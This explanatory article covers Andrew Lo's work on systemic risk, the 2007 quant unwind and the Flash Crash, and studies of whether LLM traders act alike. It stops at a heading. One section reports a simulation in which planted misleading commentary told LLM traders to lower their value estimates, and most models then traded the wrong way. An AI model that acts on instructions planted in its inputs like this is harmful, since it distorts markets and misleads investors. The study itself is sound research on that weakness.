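# Andrew Lo on AI, Herding and Systemic Risk in Financial Markets

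## What has Andrew Lo warned about, and where?

Investors who rely on similar artificial intelligence (AI) models may buy and sell the same things at the same time. When many thousands of investors sell a share together, they can push its price far below what it is worth, and the losses can spread to other shares, to lenders, and to people who have never used an AI model. The worry today centres on large language models (LLMs), which learn from huge amounts of text, answer questions in ordinary language, and can trade or give advice if set up to do so.

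Andrew W. Lo, a finance professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), has begun to study this problem. He directs MIT's Laboratory for Financial Engineering. In 1999 he founded AlphaSimplex, a quantitative investment firm (one that trades by mathematical rules), which he has since left. He was working on systemic risk, the risk that trouble spreads widely enough to stop the financial system from working normally, well before chatbots became popular. ThinkAdvisor's *MIT's Lo Predicts the Future of Finance* (2021) describes that research as a study of how the system's parts connect and how the connections affect risk.

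### Three routes to the same trade

Suppose a thousand investors sell shares in the same bank one morning. Some sell because they see others selling, setting aside what they themselves know about the bank. Economists call this herding in the strict sense.

Others never looked at anyone else's trades. They each asked an AI model about the bank and got much the same answer, either because they used the same model or because their different models drew on the same pessimistic article.

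A last group may have to sell even if they think the bank is a good investment. These investors use leverage, which means they have invested borrowed money, and this multiplies both gains and losses. When prices fall, their lenders want cash, so they sell whatever they can. Lo believes that forced sales like these hit quantitative funds in August 2007.

The three groups look identical on a price chart, so a neutral term is useful. Correlated behaviour means investors or models acting alike at the same time, whether or not any of them copies another. The cause still matters, because a remedy for one cause can be useless against the others. People who follow the crowd might stop if they trusted their own information more, but that would not change the behaviour of investors who independently arrive at the same model, or of a borrower whose lender is demanding repayment.

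Many writers use "herding" loosely for all of this. In an article about Gary Gensler, then chair of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, MIT's Sloan business school defined it as people relying on the same information and so responding in a similar way. The AI argument that carries Lo's name is about herding only in this loose sense, because it concerns investors who share models and information but need not copy anybody.

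### The record from 2024 to 2026

In March 2024, Lo and Jillian Ross, an MIT graduate student in computer science, asked in *Generative AI from Theory to Practice* (Lo and Ross, 2024) what it would take for an LLM to serve as a trusted financial adviser. By their figures, 15,114 investment advisers managed $114.1 trillion for 61.9 million clients in 2022. Most of the article deals with competence, trust and the law, but three remarks concern more than the individual client. Lo and Ross wrote that badly trained LLMs could mislead investors, wipe out savings and potentially threaten "the stability of the financial system". They recalled Knight Capital, a US broker brought down by a software fault in 2012, and asked readers to imagine small investors using similar software through an LLM linked to their brokerage accounts. They also wanted LLM advisers to respond to changing markets "without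 inducing further turmoil during turbulent times".

These lines don't really describe herding, although anyone who knows Lo's later work will be tempted to read it into them. Lo and Ross did not explain how misled savers would destabilise the system or discuss models acting alike. Knight Capital was one firm with one faulty program. The remark about turmoil comes in a passage on humility, about why a model should know the limits of its knowledge, and the turmoil could just as easily be the client's as the market's.

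In a July 2025 Bloomberg interview republished by Advisor Perspectives, Lo predicted that within five years LLMs would have the technical ability to make real investment decisions for clients. He also thought Wall Street was right to be careful, citing Knight Capital again, and said the industry needed "extra layers of protection" before the tools could be useful. His confidence in the technology came partly from experience. A year earlier, he had asked ChatGPT about the biotech stock Moderna, and it advised him to sell. He didn't, and the stock plunged.

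He was even more hopeful in a talk at Oxford. According to *Large language models to spark ‘sea change’ in investment analysis*, Lo expected AI to be able to meet an adviser's legal duties to clients in about three years. He also expected LLMs to become extremely good at trading currencies, because they can spot patterns in price charts that people cannot. He did not discuss what might happen if many trading desks' models spot the same pattern.

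Lo's 2026 talks and interviews are mostly about accountability. A human adviser in the United States generally owes clients a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to put their interests first, and can face penalties for breaking it, but a chatbot faces none. Lo told an MIT audience that if an LLM gives bad advice or trades ahead of its own client, "they will not go to prison". Vereckey reports in *Want to use AI to plan your retirement?* that Lo was otherwise impressed by the latest ChatGPT. When he asked it what to do after losing a quarter of his life savings, it expressed sympathy before giving advice, which he thought was exactly right.

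That smoothness is part of what bothers Lo. *Can ChatGPT Plan Your Retirement?*, from Harvard Griffin GSAS, records an online event for Harvard alumni at which he said that people would soon feel able to trust these models. He called that dangerous, since feeling trust is no evidence that it is deserved. He proposed that LLMs take certification exams, as human advisers do, but be held to a higher standard. He had also grown more pessimistic about regulators. In a September 2024 podcast from MIT CSAIL Alliances, the industry programme of MIT's computer science laboratory, he had said they were one or two steps behind the industry, which he considered about right. By the time of the alumni event, he thought they might be five steps behind.

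In a June article from the same programme, *AI and Financial Agents with MIT CSAIL Professor Andrew W. Lo*, Woods (2026) raises a question close to herding, but Lo's quoted answers do not address it. Woods cites a TD Bank figure that the share of Americans using AI to help manage their finances rose from 10% to 55% in a year, and asks what will happen if much of the population lets commercial LLMs steer its investing. Lo's answers concern whether the models are on the user's side ("not yet"), their tendency to sound authoritative when they are wrong, and a duty to clients that "has no teeth" while no one can punish the adviser. He also said that letting an AI agent invest on its own would be a bad mistake for now.

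*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, September 2026), a five-author study with Lo as last author, argues that models which do well when tested alone can destabilise a market when many similar ones trade in it together. It divides each trade into two parts. The corrective part responds to the gap between an asset's price and its fundamental value, which is what the asset is worth on its expected earnings. The non-corrective part is everything else, such as a reaction to a recent trend or a news story. Traders' non-corrective actions largely cancel out if they are independent, but correlated ones add up, and bringing in more traders does not remove them. In the study's simulated markets, LLM traders improved prices when their information was sound and badly distorted prices when they all read the same misleading commentary.

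Lo's public record on AI and herding is therefore thin. It consists of one paper with four co-authors, and no interview, podcast or testimony has come to light in which he discusses AI models moving together. Other people have connected him to the subject. In *The downside of AI for investment analysis*, the investment strategist Joachim Klement (2026) presents the September study as Lo's warning and does not mention Ross in the text. Frazier (2024), in *Selling Spirals*, cites Lo's proposal for encrypted monitoring of large institutions as one possible defence against an AI-driven crash, but takes the prediction of such a crash from Gensler.

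### Software error, unaccountable advice and correlated behaviour

Lo's various remarks amount to three concerns, and it is easy to run them together because all three can end in large losses.

Knight Capital illustrates the risk of software error, in which a program does something its owners never intended, too fast for anyone to step in. Such an error can ruin a firm while every other firm in the market behaves normally.

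In nearly all the interviews, Lo warns mainly about unaccountable advice. A model may sound certain when it is wrong, or a brokerage may instruct it to favour products that earn commissions, and the client has little recourse. Such advice can harm individual households without disrupting the market. Even a million people acting on bad advice could leave the market largely unmoved if the advice were wrong in different ways.

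Of the three concerns, only correlated behaviour is about herding. Many traders trading in the same direction at once can do harm even if the software works as designed and the adviser is scrupulously loyal. Lo's remarks about prison, guardrails and false confidence are about a different problem, which he has discussed far more often, so they should not count as further evidence that he fears an AI-driven crash.

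### Why good advice could still move a market

Much of Lo's interest in AI advice comes from watching people panic. In the 2024 podcast he described a former student who had sold everything during the 2008 crisis and came up to him after a talk in 2013 to ask whether it was time to buy again. By then the Dow Jones index had fallen below 7,000 and recovered to new highs. Lo and his colleagues had also studied about 600,000 accounts at a large US brokerage. When markets fall by more than 25%, he said, about 4% to 5% of households sell all their shares and move into cash. Many of these sellers had described themselves as financially sophisticated. Lo thinks selling is not always a mistake, but that failing to buy back in does lasting harm, especially to people of modest means, such as librarians and pharmacists.

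An AI adviser that is available at any hour and costs almost nothing might talk people out of panic selling. Lo's group is trying to build one for households that financial firms do not find worth serving. He plans to train it on US financial laws, regulations and court cases, which record how advisers have cheated clients, so that it learns what a fiduciary must not do. He told the podcast that the group was working with human advisers on trials to compare AI and human advice, and he intends to release the model for free. If it worked, it could steady markets as well as clients, since fewer households would sell shares at the bottom, and correlated behaviour is harmless or even useful when everyone is holding their shares.

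Giving many people the same advice becomes a problem when the advice is to trade. Klement expects that if everybody asks the same tool whether to buy or sell a company's shares, they will all get more or less the same answer. Tailoring advice to each person seems like the obvious remedy, and Lo supports tailoring, though for a different reason. In a 2024 talk transcribed by The Singju Post, he said that an adviser who gave every client the same advice could be prosecuted for ignoring their particular needs.

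But tailoring changes the size of each client's trade more reliably than its direction. Suppose a model starts to rate shares as too expensive. It might advise a retiree to sell a lot and a thirty-year-old to sell a little, and both recommendations could be sensible. If a million clients sell an average of $500 each, $500 million of shares comes onto the market, however carefully each amount was tailored.

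Fiduciary duty does not fix this either. An adviser owes it to each client separately, and a loyal adviser would try to get a client out before a fall. When one adviser does this for a million clients, their sales may cause the fall. A free and trusted model with a very large following, which is roughly what Lo hopes to build, would be more exposed to this problem than a mediocre one with few users.

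Lo suggests that users have several AI platforms criticise one another's conclusions. This is a good way to catch invented facts and arithmetic mistakes, but it is less effective against a leaning the models share, because Ross and colleagues found no significant sign that models from the same company resembled each other more than models from rival companies did.

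## What did earlier market crises teach him?

Lo's main example of investors unknowingly making the same trades is one week in August 2007, when some of the most successful hedge funds in the United States suffered record losses even though the stock market ended the week higher. Newspapers reported funds down 5% to 30% for the month. David Viniar, the finance chief of Goldman Sachs, described "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row", which are practically impossible under ordinary risk models.

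Nearly all the damage in August 2007 fell on funds that picked shares by computer model. Khandani and Lo (2007) wrote a first explanation, *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, within seven weeks. Amir Khandani was a graduate student at MIT, and Lo was both a professor and chief scientific officer of AlphaSimplex, but they had no inside information about the funds that lost money.

### How a fund comes to sell against its will

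Most of the funds in trouble ran long/short equity strategies. Such a fund buys shares it expects to do well and "shorts" shares it expects to do badly, which means it borrows them, sells them, and hopes to buy them back later for less. If the two sides are the same size, a general rise or fall in the market roughly cancels out. The fund is then "market-neutral" and earns only the difference in return between the shares it bought and the shares it shorted.

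That difference is usually small, so funds borrow to multiply it. Suppose a fund has 100 of its own capital and borrows 700 to hold 800 of stock, which is leverage of 8 to 1. (This leaves out the short side to keep the arithmetic simple.) If the stock falls 5%, the holding is worth 760 and the debt is still 700, so the fund's capital drops to 60. The fund has lost 40% of its capital, and its leverage has risen to nearly 13 to 1. To get back to 8 to 1, it can hold only 480 of stock, so it must sell 280, more than a third of what it owns.

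If one fund sells 280, the price may barely move. But if ten funds hold the same stock with the same leverage, they have to sell 2,800 at once, and buyers will want a discount. If that pushes the price down another 5%, each fund's remaining 480 becomes 456, its capital shrinks to 36, and it must sell a further 168. The two 5% falls have now wiped out 64% of every fund's capital, although nothing has happened to the company itself. A long/short fund is slightly worse off, because its short positions grow as they lose money, which leaves it with more to cut.

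An investor who started with 100 and borrowed nothing would still have about 90, and no lender to answer to.

### The unwind hypothesis

Khandani and Lo think something like this happened in 2007. They call their account the "unwind hypothesis", after the traders' word for closing out a set of positions.

They suggest it began when the owner of at least one large market-neutral portfolio sold it in a hurry on 7 and 8 August. The seller was probably a firm with several strategies that had lost money on securities tied to US subprime mortgages (home loans to people with poor credit). A firm that needed cash would have sold its shares first, because shares are much easier to sell than mortgage securities.

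The sale pushed down the shares that the portfolio had owned and pushed up those it had shorted, so any fund with similar positions lost on both sides. Many funds did have similar positions, and they need not have copied one another, because they had searched the same historical data and found the same patterns, such as the tendency of cheap shares to outperform. Many also used the same commercial risk software. As their losses mounted, these funds cut their positions, which brought a third day of losses on 9 August. Each fund acted prudently, but the combined effect of the cuts, which Khandani and Lo describe as "unintentionally coordinated", was disastrous.

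The quality of the models had little to do with the losses. Khandani and Lo imagine a popular strategy of buying every share with an odd identification number and shorting every share with an even one. The rule is absurd, but if several large funds follow it and one of them quickly closes its positions, the others still lose money.

### Testing the idea on an imaginary fund

The hedge funds would not open their books, so Khandani and Lo simulated one. They chose a "contrarian" strategy that Lo had analysed in 1990. Every day it buys the shares that did worse than average the day before and shorts those that did better. With N shares in the market, the position in share *i* is

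*w*ᵢ = −(1/N) × (*R*ᵢ − *R*ₘ)

where *R*ᵢ is the share's return on the previous day and *R*ₘ is the average return of all N shares. A share that beat the average gets a negative weight, which means a short position, and the further it strayed from the average, the larger the position.

The strategy makes money when prices bounce back and loses money when they keep moving in the same direction, which tends to happen when somebody is selling a big portfolio piece by piece. Unusual losses are therefore a sign that a large sale is under way.

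Khandani and Lo ran the strategy on about 3,700 US shares, first without extra borrowing and then with leverage of 8 to 1. They count both sides of the portfolio, so at 8 to 1 each dollar of capital supports four dollars of shares bought and four dollars shorted.

| August 2007 | Strategy, no extra borrowing | Strategy at 8 to 1 | S&P 500 index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 6 | +0.50% | +2.01% | +2.42% |
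| Tuesday 7 | −1.16% | −4.64% | +0.62% |
| Wednesday 8 | −2.83% | −11.33% | +1.44% |
| Thursday 9 | −2.86% | −11.43% | −2.95% |
| Friday 10 | +5.92% | +23.67% | +0.04% |

The leveraged version lost more than a quarter of its money in the three days to Thursday evening, then recovered most of the loss. A fund that held its positions all week would have lost 1.72%, adding up the daily returns, which is not unusual. Cutting positions on Wednesday or Thursday meant taking the losses and missing part of the recovery.

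The rebound is the best evidence for the hypothesis. If the models had stopped working, or if investors had learned something bad about the companies, prices would probably not have recovered so fast. The losses were also worst among mid-sized companies, where such funds would probably do most of their trading, since the largest companies offer them too little profit and the smallest are too hard to trade in bulk.

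### Shrinking profits, growing debts

The simulation also suggested why the funds had borrowed so much. Before trading costs, the contrarian strategy averaged a return of 1.38% a day in 1995, 0.57% in 1998 and 0.13% in 2007. Over the same period, money poured into equity hedge funds, and those in one industry database managed more than $160 billion by the start of 2007. To match its 1998 return at 2 to 1 leverage, the strategy would have needed leverage of almost 9 to 1 in 2007.

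Khandani and Lo calculated that ratio because they had no records of what funds actually borrowed. Still, their logic is persuasive. Success attracts imitators, who shrink the profits, and managers then borrow more to give clients the returns they expect. No manager can easily stop alone, because one who borrows less than competitors will report worse results in every year without a crisis.

Khandani and Lo then tested the same strategy on August 1998, when Russia defaulted on its government bonds and set off the collapse of Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that had borrowed heavily to trade bonds. Bond funds were selling in distress, but Khandani and Lo found "not a single sign of stress" in the share strategy. That is a little too strong, since their own figures show a loss of 1.62% on 31 August 1998 and a gain of 6.59% the next day, but there was no run of losses like that of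 2007. They offer three possible reasons and think each may be partly right: in 1998 fewer firms traded both bonds and shares, less money followed the share strategies, and the funds that followed them borrowed less. Lo concluded that trouble in one market could now reach an apparently unrelated one.

### What the trading records added

Khandani and Lo called all this tentative and told readers to be sceptical. They could not tell whether a lender had forced the first sale. Several managers may instead have decided, sensibly and at about the same time, to borrow less, without realising how many others held the same shares. That possibility is closer to the worry about AI, because it starts with people independently reaching the same reasonable decision.

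In a second paper, *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, Khandani and Lo (2008) analysed about 805 million trades from July to September 2007. They followed five well-known rules for picking shares, three favouring cheap shares and two favouring shares with rising prices or earnings. Funds seem to have started selling portfolios based on such rules in July. A short burst of selling came on 1 August, between 10:45 and 11:30 am, and a longer one began when the market opened on 6 August, a day earlier than Khandani and Lo had supposed in their first paper.

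The records also pointed to a second cause, the withdrawal of some market-makers, which cushion prices by standing ready to buy when others want to sell. A simulated market-maker lost money on 6 and 7 August and far more on the 8th. Khandani and Lo infer that hedge funds acting as market-makers, which unlike official ones had no duty to keep trading, pulled back on 8 August, just when other funds most needed a buyer.

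They still described their account as speculative, and they withdrew their 2007 claim that some industry insiders knew what had happened. A year after making it, they thought that even the people directly involved might not have understood the wider situation. A manager can know every position in a portfolio without knowing how many rivals hold the same ones, which helps explain why Lo has long wanted regulators to collect such data. A journal published the follow-up in 2011.

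### The Flash Crash and Knight Capital

In the next crisis, on 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered in about half an hour. Some shares in the consulting firm Accenture traded at a penny, and some in Apple at $100,000. Kirilenko and Lo (2013), in *Moore's Law versus Murphy's Law*, describe how this "Flash Crash" unfolded. An automated program very quickly sold 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 index, worth about $4.1 billion. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within seconds or minutes, bought for about ten minutes until they had as many contracts as they were willing to hold, then began selling, often to one another. Meanwhile, programs that exploit price gaps between markets spread the fall from futures to shares.

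These programs were doing different jobs, so the Flash Crash is only partly a case of correlated behaviour. The correlated part came when the high-frequency traders reached their limits and turned from buyers into sellers together. In 2015 US prosecutors charged a British trader, Navinder Sarao, with placing huge sell orders that he intended to cancel. They alleged that his orders made up 20% to 29% of all the offers to sell in that futures market for more than two hours before the crash. In *Moore's Law vs. Murphy's Law in the Financial System*, Lo (2017) considered this a plausible part of the explanation for the crash.

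Kirilenko and Lo draw the broader lesson that things go wrong "faster and bigger when computers are involved". They compare automated trading to a chainsaw, which clears brush much faster than a handsaw but causes much worse accidents. Supervisors still work at human speed, and firms racing to trade first are tempted to drop the safety checks that slow them down.

Knight Capital, which Lo still brings up in interviews, is an example of such an accident. On 1 August 2012 a faulty software installation made the firm send a flood of unintended orders. The US Securities and Exchange Commission traced the fault to a function that Knight had not used since 2003 but had never fully deleted. The orders moved the prices of almost 150 stocks within half an hour, and Knight lost $457.6 million. A competitor, GETCO, bought the firm a few months later. Better testing might have saved Knight, but it would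 not have helped the funds of August 2007, whose software was working as designed.

In the 2017 paper, Lo says these and other failures share "a coordinated response to unexpected loss". The phrase fits August 2007 very well and the Flash Crash fairly well, but it hardly fits Knight.

### Are quantitative funds still crowded?

Investors call a strategy "crowded" when so many funds follow it that they could not all exit without moving prices sharply against themselves. Some of the most detailed arguments that this danger is overstated come from firms that sell quantitative funds and would lose business if clients became afraid of it.

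*The August of our Discontent* (2017), by the large quantitative manager AQR, argues that the 2007 crisis threatened some quantitative funds and their investors, but never the financial system. It notes that the S&P 500 was flat or slightly up while the funds were losing money. This is a fair objection to Khandani and Lo, whose main evidence of wider damage that week is the market's 2.95% fall on 9 August. They attribute the fall partly to fund managers cutting risk, but the bank BNP Paribas had also just stopped withdrawals from three funds with mortgage investments, and that news could account for much of it. AQR also thought that funds were borrowing less in 2017 than in 2007, but it expected a similar crisis to happen again some day and admitted that it had no reliable way to predict one.

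Acadian's *Misplaced Anxiety?* (2026) is more reassuring. Acadian, another quantitative manager, points out that standard strategies have not recently had the spectacular returns that drew in so much money before 2007. Managers' results differ about as much as usual, whereas Acadian would expect them to converge if everyone held the same positions. Short-selling of the shares that common models dislike is no heavier than it has been for much of the period since the financial crisis. But Acadian concedes that hedge-fund leverage reached a record in 2025, that crowding is hard to detect in real time, and that some overlap is unavoidable. Even the part of its own value model that was unrelated to the standard formula would have lost money on 8 and 9 August 2007.

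The recent evidence is ambiguous. In the summer of 2025, quantitative funds lost money over several weeks with no obvious crash. According to MSCI's *Unraveling Summer 2025's Quant Fund Wobble*, volatile and heavily shorted shares were among those that rose sharply between 1 June and 25 July, and key factors (the shared traits by which models sort shares) moved about twice as much as its risk model had forecast, or more. Hedgeweek's *Quant hedge funds pare back July losses after challenging summer* puts the July loss for quantitative share funds at roughly 2%, after a late recovery. The main fund at Qube, one of the larger firms, fell 4.5% but was still up more than 13% for the year. The late rebound resembles the one in August 2007, but the losses were far smaller and slower, and neither account identifies a forced seller. As Acadian points out, funds can lose money together without any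 of them having to sell, because they dislike the same overpriced shares and other investors keep buying them.

More recently, in late June and early July 2026, quantitative funds lost about a quarter of their gains for the year, with losses in some of the most crowded parts of the market. Hedgeweek's *Crowded AI trades hit hedge funds as quant and stockpickers cut risk* reports that funds run by human stock-pickers also lost money, 2.2% on average, so computer models were not the whole problem.

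### How far the comparison with AI holds

The funds that held similar positions in August 2007 had used similar methods on the same data, and people who consult LLMs may be doing much the same thing with even less awareness of it. Better models could increase the overlap. In a hypothetical example from Acadian, one investor knows the true prospects of every share, while a crowd of others make estimates that are right on average but individually full of errors. Those errors largely cancel out in the crowd's combined holdings, so the expert's portfolio may closely resemble the crowd's. On this reasoning, a manager who improves a model can expect better returns but also a portfolio more like those of other investors.

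The lesson about speed from earlier crises applies where a model places the trades itself. People who read a model's advice, worry about it and log in to their brokerage accounts a week later act much more slowly, and a million of them will not all trade on the same morning.

The comparison is weaker for investors who don't borrow. AQR observes that the manager or the client can panic and sell an investment made without borrowing, while borrowing often adds a lender who can apply great pressure. A household that asks an LLM about its retirement savings usually has no such lender. If its shares fall 5%, it loses 5%, and nobody can make it sell, so the chain of forced sales in the ten-fund example would not start. AI advice could set off a similar spiral only if the models responded to falling prices by recommending that people sell.

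Some households do borrow to invest. Euronext's *AI selloff drives quant funds worst performance August* reports that heavy leverage among small investors in South Korea amplified many of the price swings of summer 2026. Hedge funds that trade with AI models can borrow too, so the lesson of 2007 applies to them almost unchanged, but much less to the ordinary savers for whom Lo is building his adviser.

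The same recovery may not happen in another crisis either. Khandani and Lo suggest that prices rebounded on 10 August 2007 partly because investors with spare cash noticed that shares had become oddly cheap or oddly expensive, and traded against the sellers. Those investors had to see the market differently from the funds that were selling. If both had relied on models that produced the same assessment of the fall, the buyers might have taken longer to step in.

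## Do AI traders act alike, and does that make markets less stable?

Khandani and Lo had to infer what the funds held in August 2007. LLMs are easier to study because a researcher can give several of them the same market information and compare their trades. Ross and colleagues did that, then put LLM traders into a simulated market to see what happened to the price.

### Corrective and non-corrective action

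Suppose a share trades at $100, its fundamental value is $120, and an LLM trader buys 30 shares. Ross and colleagues split that order into its corrective and non-corrective parts by writing it as

trade = λ × gap + *r*

The gap is fundamental value minus price. λ (lambda) measures how strongly the trader responds to the gap on average, and is estimated by fitting a straight line to the trader's orders at many different gaps. The corrective part of a trade is λ × gap, and the remainder, *r*, is the non-corrective part. For example, if λ is 1.2 and the trader buys 30 shares when the gap is $20, 24 of those shares are corrective and the other six are non-corrective.

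"Non-corrective" does not mean mistaken, and Ross and colleagues accept that some of it may be good reasoning. To measure how far traders' remainders point the same way, they use ρ (rho), the average correlation between two traders' remainders, which is 0 if the remainders are unrelated and 1 if they move in lockstep. If each remainder has variance σ² (a measure of how widely it swings), the variance of the average across N traders is

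(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

As N grows, the term divided by N shrinks towards zero, leaving ρσ² as the risk floor. In the study's data, σ² is 0.021 and the floor is 0.010, so ρ is about 0.48.

| Number of traders | Variance of the average, ρ ≈ 0.48 | Variance of the average, independent traders |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.021 | 0.021 |
| 10 | 0.011 | 0.0021 |
| 1,000 | 0.010 | 0.000021 |

Increasing the number of independent traders from one to a thousand removes 99.9% of the variance. With the correlated models, the same increase removes only about half, so even a very large group of them is no steadier than about two independent traders. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) cites an even lower figure from other research, in which ten LLM forecasters in a prediction market were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones.

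The formula is ordinary statistics. It also describes the limit on how much risk an investor can remove by holding many shares that rise and fall together. Evidence is needed on how large ρ is and whether it grows as models improve.

### Are better models more alike?

Ross and colleagues gave seven LLMs 64 market scenarios that varied the gap, the recent price trend, the volatility and analysts' views. They asked each model about each scenario five times and averaged its answers. Then they removed the corrective part and compared what was left across all 21 pairs of models. They measured each model's general ability with two public benchmarks unrelated to trading: MMLU-Pro, which tests knowledge and reasoning, and Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by human preference.

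Pairs of more capable models had more similar remainders. Capability and whether the two models came from the same company together accounted for 47.5% of the variation in similarity with Arena ratings as the measure of capability, and 58% with MMLU-Pro. Coming from the same company was not a significant predictor in either case. If these results hold, buying models from several suppliers would do little to make trading more varied.

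The 21 pairs are weaker evidence than 21 independent observations because they come from only seven models. Each model appears in six pairs, so one unusual model can tilt the whole pattern, and a standard significance test that treats the pairs as independent will overstate how certain the result is. The finding about companies is weaker still. The paper lists eight models rather than seven, two each from Meta, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Leaving out any one model gives only three same-company pairs, far too few to show that the supplier doesn't matter.

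Another problem is that the remainders still include the models' responses to the trends and analysts' views they all saw, because the researchers removed only the response to the gap. Two models that both sensibly marked down a share after a bad analyst report would therefore count as correlated, while a weak model that answered erratically would look independent. Some of the rise in similarity may mean only that better models respond to the scenarios more consistently. Ross and colleagues do not settle the cause, but suggest it might be overlapping training data or training towards answers that people prefer.

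Greater similarity also doesn't necessarily mean a higher floor. The floor is ρ multiplied by σ², and a better model might have a higher ρ but a smaller σ², because its remainders vary less. Ross and colleagues make this point, but they report one floor for the whole group, not separate floors for weaker and stronger models.

Research outside finance gives some support to the claim about ability. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), by Elliot Kim and colleagues, found on three datasets that more accurate models make similar mistakes. According to Ross and colleagues, the study covered more than 350 models, found roughly 60% agreement on incorrect answers, and traced this agreement to shared architectures, which suggests that common origins may matter after all.

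### Markets with good and bad information

Traders in the simulated market bought and sold a single asset for 100 rounds. The asset's fundamental value began at 100, jumped to 120 a third of the way through and dropped to 90 after two-thirds. Each market contained copies of one LLM, alongside noise traders that bought and sold at random. The LLM traders received the price, its recent history, their own cash and share holdings, and a rough estimate of the asset's value. After each round the price moved according to the balance of buying and selling.

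When the LLMs had sound information, the price stayed closer to fundamental value as they replaced more of the noise traders. This held for all three models tested. When only LLMs traded, the average pricing error was about 1.3 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, 1.7 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.1 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. These differences followed λ, since Gemini placed the largest orders for a given gap and Sonnet the smallest. Acting alike helped here because the traders were all buying an asset that was underpriced.

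Ross and colleagues then added eight comments to every trader's information in every round. In one version, the comments were generic and pointed in different directions. In the other, all eight said that the estimate of the asset's value was 25% to 30% too high and that traders should use a lower one. A trader who takes 25% off an estimate of 120 gets 90, and so sells an asset worth 120 when the price is 100.

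| Model | Orders in the right direction, mixed commentary | Orders in the right direction, false commentary |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 100% | 68% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 42% |

Sonnet, the strongest of the three on general tests, did worse than chance. Under the false commentary, the pricing error grew with the share of LLM traders, and in markets with only LLMs it was five to seven times as large as in a market of noise traders.

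That number is striking, but the commentary was not only gloomy. It also gave traders a wrong estimate and instructed them to act on it, so the test partly measures how closely a model follows the text it is given. People might have done badly too, but the study had no human traders for comparison. The only other traders in the market acted at random, so there was nobody like the buyers who stepped in during August 2007.

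The study also did not test whether a market of different strong models is less stable than a market of different weak ones, as the paper's title implies. The comparison of seven models involved no market, and each simulated market used only one model family.

Some of the correlation in the simulated markets also came from the set-up. The traders started with similar portfolios, so they ran out of cash or shares at about the same time, whichever model they used. The researchers ran each condition only five times with sound information and three times with commentary. They varied the share of LLM traders but not the total number of traders, and they say the effect of population size still needs testing. All the models were smaller or older than the best available in late 2026. If models do become more alike as they become more capable, newer ones will resemble each other more than these did,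 though they may also be harder to fool.

Ross and colleagues acknowledge that a market with one asset, an externally set value and simple rules for how orders move prices differs greatly from a real one. Real assets move together, buyers can withdraw and traders adapt, and any of these could strengthen or weaken the effect. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (2026), a later simulation of AI wealth management, also describes the finding as specific to a single-asset market.

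### Do LLMs follow the crowd?

None of these experiments tested herding in the strict sense, because they never set a trader's own information against what other traders were doing. Hansen and Lee (2025), two Federal Reserve economists who were not speaking for the institution, did test it in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*. They repeated an experiment that earlier researchers had run with 32 finance professionals in London.

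In the experiment, an asset is worth either 0 or 100, and eight traders act one after another. Each sees the price, all the earlier trades, and a private white or blue signal that is right 70% of the time. Hansen and Lee used four LLMs: two versions of Claude, Meta's Llama 3 and Amazon's Nova Pro.

When the price adjusted fully to each trade, traders always did best to follow their own hints. The LLMs did so in 61% of decisions and the professionals in 46%. When the price adjusted too slowly, copying others was sometimes better, but the LLMs still followed their own hints in 97% of decisions, compared with 51% for the professionals. The LLMs never herded in either version.

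The difference in actual herding is smaller than those percentages suggest. In an updated version of the paper, Hansen and Lee (2026) break down the human results and show that the professionals clearly herded in only about 5% to 6% of decisions. More often they declined to trade regardless of their hint, or bet against the crowd.

The LLMs also acted independently partly because they reasoned badly. In one round, the price stood at 62 after four purchases and one sale. Claude 3.7 received a bad hint, valued the asset at 30 (a 30% chance of 100) and chose to sell. Given the earlier trades, the asset was worth 83 even with the bad hint, so buying was the better choice.

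Hansen and Lee then added a line to the prompt that explicitly said when following the herd was optimal. In the version with the slow price, the LLMs now herded in 47% of decisions, although herding was optimal in about 82%. Hansen and Lee describe this as guiding the models to maximise profit, but the herding came from the instruction about when to herd. When they told the models only to act as profit-maximising professionals or robo-advisers, the results stayed close to the original ones.

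This experiment does not rebut Ross and colleagues. When the price adjusted slowly, three of the four LLMs followed their own hint every time. They all used the same rule and traded differently only when the experiment gave them different hints. If they had all received the same bad hint, they would all have sold.

In two parts of the experiment, AI traders acted alike without copying each other. In one round, every trader running on Claude 3.5 declined to trade on a bad hint because it valued the asset at exactly the price, 30. When Hansen and Lee changed the colours so that red meant good news and green meant bad, Claude 3.5 got every decision wrong, while the newer Claude 3.7 was largely unaffected.

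### A run on an investment fund

Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, in *Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank working paper, studied a problem in which each investor has to guess what the others will do. A fund has 50 investors, and 30 of them must decide whether to withdraw 1 now or stay for a later payment. Withdrawals force the fund to sell assets at a loss, which leaves less for those who stay. If W other investors withdraw, staying pays

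2θ × (50 − 1.25W)/(50 − W)

where θ (theta) is the strength of the economy on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose θ is 0.6. If nobody else withdraws, staying pays 1.20. If 20 others withdraw it pays 1, the same as leaving, and if all 29 do it pays only 0.79.

When θ is below 0.5, it is always better to withdraw, and when it is above about 0.77, it is always better to stay. The LLM investors, all copies of DeepSeek R1 with identical prompts, chose correctly in both cases. Between those values, some stayed and others withdrew. Some of their written reasoning assumed that everyone would see the benefit of staying, while some assumed a rush to withdraw or prepared for the worst. Anand and colleagues had set the models' randomness to its minimum, so tiny numerical differences between runs were apparently enough to change the reasoning.

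The investors reasoned more alike when each received a slightly different private estimate of θ. They all adopted the same kind of rule, which was to withdraw if their estimate fell below a cut-off. At a true θ of 0.55, 16 withdrew and 14 stayed because their estimates differed.

Simpler programs that learn by trial and error were more dangerous. When the fund could default, these programs withdrew in large numbers even where staying was clearly better, because they had learned from occasional total losses to avoid staying. In the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Does artificial intelligence pose a threat to financial stability?* (2025), co-author Sophia Kazinnik says LLMs give "more stability, but less predictability". The LLM results come from one model and three runs of each setting, so they cannot show whether investors using different models would split in the same way.

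### Why the experiments disagree

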